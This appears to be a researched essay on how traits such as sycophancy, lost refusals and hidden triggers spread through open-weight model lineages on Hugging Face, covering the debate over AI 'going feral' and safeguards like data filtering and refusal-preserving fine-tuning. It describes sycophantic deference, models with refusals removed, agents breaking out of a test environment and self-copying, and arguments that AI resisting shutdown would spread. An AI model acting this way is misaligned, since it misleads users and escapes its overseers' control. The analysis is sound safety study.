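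Error rates then rose in all five models, by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite a common misconception, 5.2 on requests involving conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates of 4–35% on these tests. On the plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and about 11 when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

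To check that warmth caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise. Across tests, these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing an unaltered model to be warm through its system prompt also increased errors, but less consistently.

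The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most uploaders don't check both refusals and benchmark scores, and someone who did would probably conclude that nothing had gone wrong with a warm model.

In the Price equation, the extra errors are transmission bias, so warm derivatives would raise a hub's average error rate even without selection, if people made enough of them. Selection would add to this only if warm models had more descendants than other models. Companies such as Replika and Character.ai build products around companionship, so there is demand for warmth. But participants in the experiment that varied tone didn't rate warm replies higher, and no one seems to have compared downloads of warm and neutral derivatives.

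### Sycophancy from parent to child

To find out whether sycophancy is spreading through lineages, researchers would have to give parent models and their derivatives the same test, then track which models people build on. No published study seems to have done this for derivatives on a hub. The claim that user preference is making lineages more sycophantic is therefore inferred from experiments on people and on single models.

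The closest measurements come from developers' own versions of their models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lines. Each line runs from a model that has had only the first stage of training, through one or more later stages, to the released assistant. Tülu-3 starts from the same weights as Meta's Llama-3.1 assistant but was made by a different developer.

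They separated two things that most tests of sycophancy mix together. Suppose a model prefers its own answer *a* to another option *x*. Its lead is

gap₀ = log *p*₀(*a*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is the probability it gives each option when the user has expressed no opinion. The user then says "I think the answer is *x*", and the lead shrinks to a new value, gap(*s*). The push is the amount lost, gap₀ − gap(*s*). The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as gap₀.

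If a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the other option 20%, its lead, measured as the log of their ratio, is log 3, or about 1.10. If a user's support for the other option cuts that lead by 0.85, the model still leads by 0.25 and keeps its answer. Another model that starts at 40% and 25% has a lead of only 0.47, so the same shift changes its answer. The user's opinion affected both models equally, but a test that counts changed answers would label only the second one sycophantic.

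By this measure, models defer to a claim in the question before any training on human ratings. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in each model line on four sets of questions, and the released model agreed with its base in 196 of 200 cases. Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times as large, so the released models were less likely to change an answer even when they gave the user's claim as much weight as before.

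Giving in to pushback during a conversation has a different origin. After the model had answered correctly, the researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. When the user's reply named a different answer, the later-stage models switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

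One part of sycophantic behaviour passes down almost unchanged, while another depends on later training. Harmful requests show a similar pattern, since fine-tuned models still recognise the harm but refuse less. Developers' choices clearly matter. In the Tülu-3 line, the tendency to give in was strongest after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and training on preference ratings then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 line, it grew at every stage. The Tülu-3 result is some evidence against the idea that ratings make models sycophantic, since they seem to have helped. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also compares stages, using OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, but developers made these versions too.

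Most people who make a derivative for conversation probably start from a released assistant, so their models inherit whatever sycophancy the developer left in it. This would make sycophancy common on a hub even without selection among derivatives, because each new base model would introduce it again.

### Families and sizes

If some families are more sycophantic, the rise of Qwen as the most common parent could also change how sycophantic derivatives are on average. Two studies found Qwen models more sycophantic than Gemma models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), models had to choose between two answers to a philosophical question after the user gave an opinion. Qwen3-32B took the user's side 84% of the time and Gemma-2-27B 59.7%, where random choice would give 50%. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models abandoned their position on a topic, and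 found rates of 40% for Mistral models, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma. On those figures, the shift from Mistral to Qwen as the most popular parent would have made derivatives slightly less sycophantic.

Differences within a family can be much larger. In the second study, Gemma-2-2B reversed its position on 51.7% of topics and Gemma-2-9B on 8.1%. Small models account for most downloads on Hugging Face, so if they are generally more sycophantic, sycophancy could be spreading because people choose small models. That seems at least as plausible as people choosing models for their flattery. But two Gemma models are too few to establish that small models are generally more sycophantic, and Yao and colleagues also found that a user's claim swayed larger Llama and Qwen models about as much as smaller ones.

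Size may also explain some of the difference between open and closed models. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, all eight closed models reversed their position on 17.5% of topics or fewer, as did only two of the nine open models. Several of the open models were far smaller than any model a leading company sells.

The same study found that models with higher scores on Arena were less sycophantic. It treats the scores as a measure of capability, but they come from people's votes between pairs of answers. If voters strongly favoured flattery, we would expect the opposite pattern. Only 12 models had a score, and the better ones probably won votes for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared replies from the same model, so agreement could have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than being good at the task.

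### What role-players want

Users might seem most likely to reward flattery in role-play, because they talk to a character for pleasure. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the paid service OpenRouter. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models handled in mid to late 2025, and programming for 15–20%. Among Chinese open models, role-play accounted for about 33%, and programming and technology together for 39%.

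These shares come from an automatic classifier run on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The discount probably matters more to hobbyists who pay for their own chats than to companies with confidential code, so the 52% figure may be too high. The role-play category is also broad. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens involved role-playing games, 15.6% were help for writers and 15.4% were adult content.

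There seems to be no comparable figure for 2026. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. By June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, they handled 69.1% of the tokens from models he could class as open or closed. Programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. If programmers have since moved to open models, role-play's share of open-model use has probably fallen, even if people role-play as much as before.

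Aubakirova and colleagues say that makers of role-play models fine-tune them on dialogue and train them to stay in character. They also think weaker content filters attract role-players to open models. OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* says people choose models for consistent personas, natural dialogue and coherence over long sessions. Neither source lists flattery, and some role-players must want a model that can oppose them, because a villain who keeps agreeing with the hero is unconvincing.

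Playing a character may affect how truthful a model is. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) examines whether playing agreeable characters makes models sycophantic, in 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights. The user of a story-telling app may not mind if a devoted companion praises everything. But somebody can also merge the same fine-tune into another model or use it for ordinary advice, and then it matters whether the model remains agreeable when it isn't playing the character. Nobody seems to have tested this in published role-play models.

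Role-players may also have little influence on the next generation of models, because their tastes matter most for models that few people can build on. On OpenRouter in 2025, role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, but DeepSeek's own models are too large for most hobbyists to retrain. Programming made up 40–60% of the tokens for Qwen, the family with the most derivatives on Hugging Face.

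Role-players who use OpenRouter also seem to rely mainly on developers' own releases. In early December 2026, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 flash topped its role-play page. But that ranking counts all of a model's tokens, including those from programmers, so it's a weak guide to what role-players use. Specialised fine-tunes may be more popular among people who run models at home, whose usage OpenRouter can't count.

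### Pressure against flattery

People do sometimes object to flattery. The reaction to the GPT-4o update suggests that users who like a little agreement can find a lot of it embarrassing or alarming. Some hobbyists promote their models as a response to a related complaint. One role-play fine-tune of Mistral's Nemo is called UnslopNemo, after "slop", the users' word for stock phrases that language models overuse. Clichés and flattery are different faults, but both objections show people selecting against habits that ordinary training produces. Nobody seems to have counted such models or compared their downloads with those of similar fine-tunes.

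A small team can also reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that made SmolLM3-3B less sycophantic, and repeats it on Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Developers can therefore make a derivative more honest than its parent, but this doesn't show that other people would choose to build on it.

Programmers are probably the largest group with a reason to avoid flattery. Code that doesn't work usually fails quickly, whereas someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never learn that the advice was bad. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programmers readily move to whichever open model currently writes the best code. In mid-2025, Chinese models handled most of the programming done with open models, but by the last quarter models from elsewhere handled more than half. This switching should favour accuracy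 more strongly than a half-point preference for agreement favours sycophancy.

Accuracy and independence do not always go together, however, as the arithmetic experiment showed. If a programmer is usually right about where a bug is, a model that looks where they suggest will serve them well except when they are wrong. Selection for working code would disfavour deferential models only if users made enough mistakes for deference to harm the results.

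Selecting against sycophancy also requires a good measure of it. If developers advertise how rarely their models change an answer, they can most easily improve the figure by making the models more certain of everything, including their mistakes. Yao and colleagues tested whether 13 models kept a firmly held answer when the user merely objected, gave more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and changed their answers more readily when they had been unsure. Some models did one of these things, but none did all three.

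## Breeding or natural selection: the dispute over what kind of evolution this is

Since 2023, a few biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether the evolution of AI is more like breeding or natural selection. Nearly all the selection on a model hub comes from people choosing one model over another, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed. Most dogs bred this way are harmless to their owners. But when antibiotics kill off the weaker bacteria, the resistant ones that people least want survive without anyone choosing them. The researchers mostly worry about AI systems far more independent than anything on Hugging Face, but open-weight models have become part of the dispute.

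### From competition to selfish AI

The best-known argument for alarm comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, because those who hold back for the sake of safety will lose to those who don't.
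3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It sometimes produces altruism, but only in circumstances that AI development is unlikely to provide.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Behaviour is "selfish" here if it helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not anybody intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes somebody's job often is too.

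Hendrycks gives the example of companies that set limits on their AI agents. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "don't break the law", so it will generally do better. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off. The second is more likely to still be running in a few years, and its successors will probably resemble it. This can happen without anyone wanting an AI that resists being switched off. He also expects sycophancy to spread, because people who reward answers they believe to be right will sometimes reward answers that share their mistakes.

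His evidence that competition erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It plays better and can learn other games, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. The decline in transparency looks like hitchhiking, since developers wanted performance and the methods that performed best happened to be opaque. The example supports the claim that competition can erode a property people value, but it doesn't show that competition produces selfishness, because AlphaZero is no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

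### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the journal PNAS. They write about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, as it appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, such systems could evolve in a "breeder" setting, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, or in an "ecosystem" setting, where an open environment determines which systems spread and human control erodes.

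Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from digital worlds such as Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in these worlds even though nobody rewarded cheating, and parasites of the parasites followed. Most current uses of evolutionary methods in AI are breeder settings, such as generating many versions of a prompt and keeping those that score best on a test.

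The three researchers take a more cautious position than Hendrycks, because they don't claim that AI is already evolving in the dangerous way. They think it is getting close, for two reasons.

Farmers bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the cow or the beet to escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could eventually help a system to deceive them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects.

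The other reason is that anyone can cheaply copy and alter an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three researchers write, in a passage quoted by their critic Maarten Boudry, that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They also point out that selection happens at several stages. A developer may pick the most docile version of a model, but a platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions that are useful for attacks. Later selection can therefore undo the developer's choice.

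### Domesticated, but not necessarily safe

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) made the main reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but so can dog breeding. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they aren't enough to predict which traits will spread. They argue that selfishness is common in nature because selection there is blind, with nobody choosing the parents for a purpose. They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drawing a conclusion that follows only from blind selection.

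The two philosophers call a population **domesticated** if people control its reproduction, and **feral** if it has escaped that control and reproduces by itself. House cats are one borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or at least didn't breed from them, so many breeds became meek. But people have also bred dogs to fight. The philosophers warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army that kept selecting the most lethal AI system, for example, would have a domesticated population of weapons.

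They also doubt that competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts all punish airlines for accidents. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. The comparison is weaker still for model hubs. Airline passengers want safe planes because they would be hurt in a crash, whereas someone who downloads an uncensored model to write scam messages won't be the victim. A hobbyist who publishes a careless fine-tune also has much less to lose than an airline.

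They also argue that natural selection is weaker where traits pass sideways between lineages, and they expect open-source AI to be especially prone to this. On Hugging Face, merges are much rarer than derivatives with a single parent, so merging mixes lineages less than they might have expected, although training data can also carry traits between them. In any case, sideways transfer needn't weaken selection much. Bacteria often swap genes, and this is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

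### Thousands of breeders

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered the PNAS article's claims about open weights. Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS later published a condensed version as a commentary.

Boudry argues that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. Countless people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan, and we still call that domestication. If somebody breeds a model for fraud, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. He adds that a variety of selectors should make one dangerous type less likely to take over, because people with different tastes will breed AI in different directions, as they did with dogs.

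He is surely right that selection by many breeders is still breeding. The claim about variety fits the hub less well. People adapt models for medicine, role-play, Korean and hundreds of other purposes, but they tend to start from the same few parent models, especially Qwen, and use the same tools. Varied tastes produce variety only in the traits people choose. For instance, some Japanese models inherited Qwen's political refusals, though their makers probably just wanted good Japanese.

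Boudry had a different convergence in mind, toward AI that seeks dominance. No one seems to have measured anything like that across a hub. His argument also gives little reason to worry less about misuse, since one suitable model is enough for that.

He argues that greater ability needn't threaten control, citing chess programs, which have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than before. But skill at chess doesn't help a program escape from a computer, whereas skill at writing code and persuading people could, and developers are selecting for both.

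### The exchange of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle, arguing that if the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, governments should prepare for it instead of waiting for certainty. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution can also cause harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to deaths from air pollution caused by coal and other fossil fuels. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the disagreement about precaution makes no practical difference to that policy.

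The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues say that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behavior, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and that this will miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though he agrees it carries some risk.

If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 requests, a test with 300 requests has about a 3% chance of revealing the failure. A failure with a trigger may be harder still to find. Dubiński and colleagues' student models answered in French only when a question contained a woman's name, and nobody would notice this without asking such a question. Breeding by appearance works well for traits the breeder can see, such as a dog's temper, but badly for a trait that first appears when it is too late to prevent the harm.

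Their argument about deception is partly about what the word means. Boudry says that deception in the biological sense requires a deceiver that can gain from it. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but moths with better false eyes leave more offspring. He argues that a language model doesn't gain in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

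The merges on Hugging Face's old leaderboard may be a counterexample. Memorised test answers made models look more capable than they were, and could spread because people chose which models to merge by their scores. That would be false information helping a model to reproduce. Hugging Face responded with harder tests, as Boudry would expect of human breeders. Still, the process did not require an AI with goals of its own, and it could happen wherever people choose models by a measure that a model can satisfy without having the quality they want.

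The last disagreement is about how close feral AI is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They say this isn't yet a result of evolution, but it would make an ecosystem setting possible. Boudry had objected to their question about whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", since the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with an immense history of selection in the wild, and AI has no such history. They reply that they meant people knew how such a virus could emerge and could have regulated the routes more strictly.

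A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay thinks the boundary has already gone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack shows that agents can act together without permission. To count as feral evolution, it would also have had to involve lasting copies of the agents, with differences that affected which ones made more copies.

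### Measuring evolvability

If the danger depends on the setting, regulators need a way to tell which setting a system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers five properties. They have AI agents in mind, but the same properties can be assessed in an ordinary fine-tuned chatbot uploaded to Hugging Face.

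| Property | Example | Does an ordinary derivative have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | The system starts new copies of itself | No, people copy it |
| Heritable persistence | Adapters, memories or code carry over to later versions | Yes, in its weights |
| Sources of variation | Fine-tuning, merging or rewriting | Yes, but people start the process |
| Selection pressure | Benchmarks, engagement or market success | Yes |
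| Access to its environment | Browsers, cloud computers or robots | Depends on how people run it |

Almost any popular open-weight chatbot has at least three of the five, so a simple count wouldn't separate a harmless fine-tune from a system that is about to go feral. Autonomous replication has to count for much more than the rest. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer is always yes for an open-weight model, so it would be more useful to ask whether the model can become one without people.

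They also suggest conditions for releasing an agent, including that it can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, runs in a closed environment and passes tests of whether people can shut it down. These rules are sensible, but the proposal gives no figure for how much variation or how many unsupervised copies would be too many.

Two of the proposal's requirements would be hard to meet on a hub. Developers would have to keep records of the adapters, merges and prompts that went into each system, but most models on Hugging Face don't even name a parent. They would also have to be able to revoke each variant, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. This may be why it is aimed at developers of powerful agents rather than everyone who uploads a model.

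### Three cases from a hub

The uncensored Mistral model that a company paid a hobbyist to make is clearly a case of breeding. It is also an example of the danger described in the PNAS article, because other people later removed a trait that the original developer presumably wanted. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither helps much in deciding how dangerous the model is.

An uncensored model has lost its tendency to refuse its user's requests. It is therefore more obedient than its parent, and the danger comes from what people ask it to do. In Hendrycks's terms, it would be selfish if its compliance made it spread at other people's expense, but nobody has yet shown that uncensored models are copied more often than similar models that refuse. The case is good evidence that open weights allow misuse, but it provides very little evidence about AI escaping from human control.

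In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusal. There was no selection among the parent models, blind or deliberate, so the change came from transmission alone.

People controlled the reproduction of these models completely, so Boudry and Friederich would have to call them domesticated. This is consistent with *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, which notes that domestication has always worked partly through unintended effects of human propagation. The two philosophers also mention domestic potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A chat model is a close parallel because it still has the harmful knowledge from its first stage of training, and fine-tuning can weaken whatever suppressed that knowledge.

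But the case does weaken their argument for optimism, which is that human selectors will favour traits such as docility and weed out dangerous ones. People can control which models reproduce without controlling every trait those models pass on, and they can't weed out a change they haven't tested for. Someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise emails will check the summaries, but probably won't check whether it will explain how to rob a bank. This supports what Müller and colleagues say about judging AI by its visible behaviour, although the hidden fault here is common rather than rare, and a short test would reveal it.

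The account that has published more compressed uncensored models than any other takes requests from the public. If the owner of such an account used a script to download, compress and publish any model people asked for, nobody at the account would decide whether a model ought to spread.

People still choose which models to request, and the models do nothing to get themselves copied, so the copying is still under human control, even if it might look otherwise. Boudry made a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine. In that system, AI agents rewrite their own code to produce new versions, but their reproductive success depends on coding tests that people picked.

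In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that AI's reliance on human developers and hardware doesn't rule out natural selection, since parasites also depend on hosts they didn't build. On this view, selection acts on the traits and patterns of weights that make copying more likely, rather than on the whole model. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks human involvement makes natural selection impossible, but it doesn't show that selection on a hub is blind. A pattern of weights that gives a model good Korean, for example, can spread because people choose it, as floppy ears did in dogs.

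A more basic limit on the automated account's role in evolution is that it makes near-perfect copies, and these compressed copies hardly ever have descendants. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they multiply without a source of variation. The account can't turn an uncensored model into anything new, but it can make that model far more common, which matters for safety.

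That would change if the owner also automated the choosing and altering. For example, a program could fine-tune popular models, publish the results, wait a month and then use the most downloaded ones as the next parents. A person would have written the rule, as the researchers did in the simulated market, but nobody would be looking at the models. If the users were also programs, even the preferences behind the downloads would no longer be directly human. It is hard to name the exact step at which such a system changes from breeding to an ecosystem, which is a good argument for thresholds.

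### Where the hub is silent

Model hubs provide evidence about some premises of the dispute and none about others.

| Premise | Evidence from model hubs |
|---|---|
| AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions | Strong, for the few traits that researchers have measured |
| Later selectors can undo a developer's choices | Strong, for refusal |
| Varied tastes produce varied models | Mixed, because people share parents and tools |
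| Selection favours traits that harm people | Weak, for lack of fair comparisons |
| More capable AI is harder to control | None |
| AI that reproduces by itself becomes selfish | None |

The last two concern systems that act and copy themselves. A model on Hugging Face is a file that stays where it is until a person or a program downloads it, so the number of uncensored models there is not evidence for or against the claim that AI is going feral. Experiments on self-copying agents could provide evidence. Digital worlds like Tierra could too, if someone can show that much larger and more complicated systems would behave the same way.

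The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about what would happen if AI started to reproduce in the wild. They agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous and that nobody should release such systems. Boudry thinks it plausible that someone eventually will, by accident or on purpose, and that eliminating them completely would be very hard, because imperfect control favours whatever evades it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting feral AI. Szathmáry, in the statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that evolvable AI may replace humans or at least dominate them.

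## What could change which traits spread

The average model on a hub changes because developers release new base models, people alter the models they copy, and users prefer some models to others. Someone who wants to keep a harmful trait from spreading can intervene in any of these three processes.

### Leaving knowledge out of the base model

A chat model that refuses to explain something usually still knows it, so later training can bring the knowledge out again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried never teaching it in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon. Their filter had three steps:

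1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology.
2. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. More than 90% pass this way.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to keep.

The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, or 8.42% of those in the main stage of training.

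It's hard to check that a model doesn't know something. The usual test asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

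The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards have generally failed within a few hundred training steps, while the filtering remained effective for 10,000.

The researchers also ran a milder test, which matters more for lineages. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for ordinary retraining. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations when a dangerous subject comes up, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about dangerous biology than before. Careless retraining can wear away a model's refusals, but a filtered model's ignorance should last through many generations of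 it, because the weights contain no dangerous knowledge for retraining to uncover. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered only one generation.

### How the knowledge gets back in

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when the researchers fine-tuned the models first. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the answers in the prompt.

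In 2025 they didn't think this mattered much, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. The lead author has changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments, so a capable model clearly provides more than access to the facts. He now worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering. A commenter on the same page adds that a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. We can't learn whether that will happen by testing small models with fairly little training.

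Filtering is also harder when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. In autumn 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to curb the model's hacking ability. O'Brien calls the results on Moonshot's private tests "pretty weak". The results are probably weak because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and programming skill is one of the main things people want from a model. In November, Stokel-Walker found an uploader advertising an "unrestricted" version of the model.

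*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review written with advisers from 30 countries, similarly suggests that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering would do little against sycophancy, because nobody can remove every example of one person agreeing with another.

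Selection can also undo the benefit of filtering. If one developer filters its models and another doesn't, people who want help with an attack will build on the unfiltered ones. Filtering lowers the danger across a hub only if the developers of all the strongest open models do it, or if the unfiltered models are much weaker. Old unfiltered models will stay online in either case, but they matter less as newer ones overtake them.

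### Fine-tuning that protects refusal

Most base models will still contain dangerous knowledge, so it would help if ordinary fine-tuning stopped eroding their refusals. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri designed RefusalGuard to prevent this erosion. The method is based on their finding that refusal depends on a small set of directions in a model's activations, which fine-tuning disturbs.

RefusalGuard keeps the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the activations. Before training, it finds the refusal directions in the original model and collects them in a matrix *B*, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. If an edit changes the activations by δ, then *BB*ᵀδ is the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. Training minimises the usual loss on the new task plus a penalty that grows with ‖*BB*ᵀδ‖². This discourages changes that affect refusal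 while leaving the model free to change in every other direction.

RefusalGuard kept compliance with harmful requests at about the original level in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the models performed competitively on the new tasks. In the same researchers' tests, a Llama model given ordinary LoRA training complied with 33–39% of harmful requests.

RefusalGuard's edits would be harder to spread through a hub than a LoRA adapter. An adapter can be added to the weights to make an ordinary model file, but RefusalGuard's edits take place while the model is running. Anyone who copies only the weights gets the original model, with its refusals but without the new skill. People who compress and merge models would need software that handles the edits, and they have little reason to install it.

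### Patching a derivative afterwards

Han and Takahashi tested published derivatives of small Llama and Qwen models and also tried to repair them. They gave the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts, and used the difference between its average activations for each kind as a "safety direction". They then turned this direction into a tiny adapter that can be attached to any derivative of the same model without further training, and removed just as easily.

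In the Llama group, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the group had lost. The models accepted harmless requests about as often as before. Their general ability hardly changed, so the patch did not restore the 9.5 points they had lost there. Across all four of the researchers' measures, which include help with cyberattacks, the patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost.

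The Qwen derivatives hadn't become less safe on average, and the patch made them safer than the original. But with Qwen, gains in safety more often came with refusals of harmless requests or a loss of ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch can withstand someone trying to defeat it. People already remove refusals by suppressing a direction of this kind, so publishing an effective one may help them too.

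### Who would bother?

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write fiction gains nothing from protecting its refusals, and may not want them. A company that builds a product on someone else's derivative has more reason to use a patch. But if the company patches only its own copy, the version on the hub and the models other people make from it remain unpatched.

Changing the training software seems more promising than persuading thousands of uploaders. Nearly all adapters use LoRA and many model cards are automatically generated, so people evidently accept what their tools give them. If the most popular training programs protected refusal by default, careless uploaders would adopt that protection too.

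Even an imperfect default could make a large difference if losses accumulate over generations. If each generation loses a fifth of the refusals it inherits, the fifth-generation descendants of a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would refuse only 32%. If a better default cut the loss to a twentieth, they would refuse 77%. No one seems to have tried such a default on a large scale. It would not stop people who remove refusals deliberately, because they would switch it off.

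Those people remain a problem for every method that works on a finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge after training. They concluded in November 2025 that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature", and that still seems right. In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien wrote that developers of open models were "only now barely investing" in filtering, which he considers the simplest approach.

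### What Hugging Face removes

A hub can directly influence which models spread, because a model that people can't find or download won't have many descendants there. Hugging Face's rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the rules with commentary. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material, and the company can delete content or close accounts.

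It is harder to tell when a model breaks the rule about cyberattacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another version without safeguards on the site, which people could download after accepting some conditions. A third version, from someone else, was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one.

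The word "designed" may be part of the explanation. A model with no refusals will help with an attack whatever its maker intended, but a moderator who has to judge intent will look at the name and description. The company has been inconsistent about other kinds of model too. It once took down models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes. In July 2025, journalists sent it a list of models for making sexual deepfakes. It removed some but didn't ban the prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

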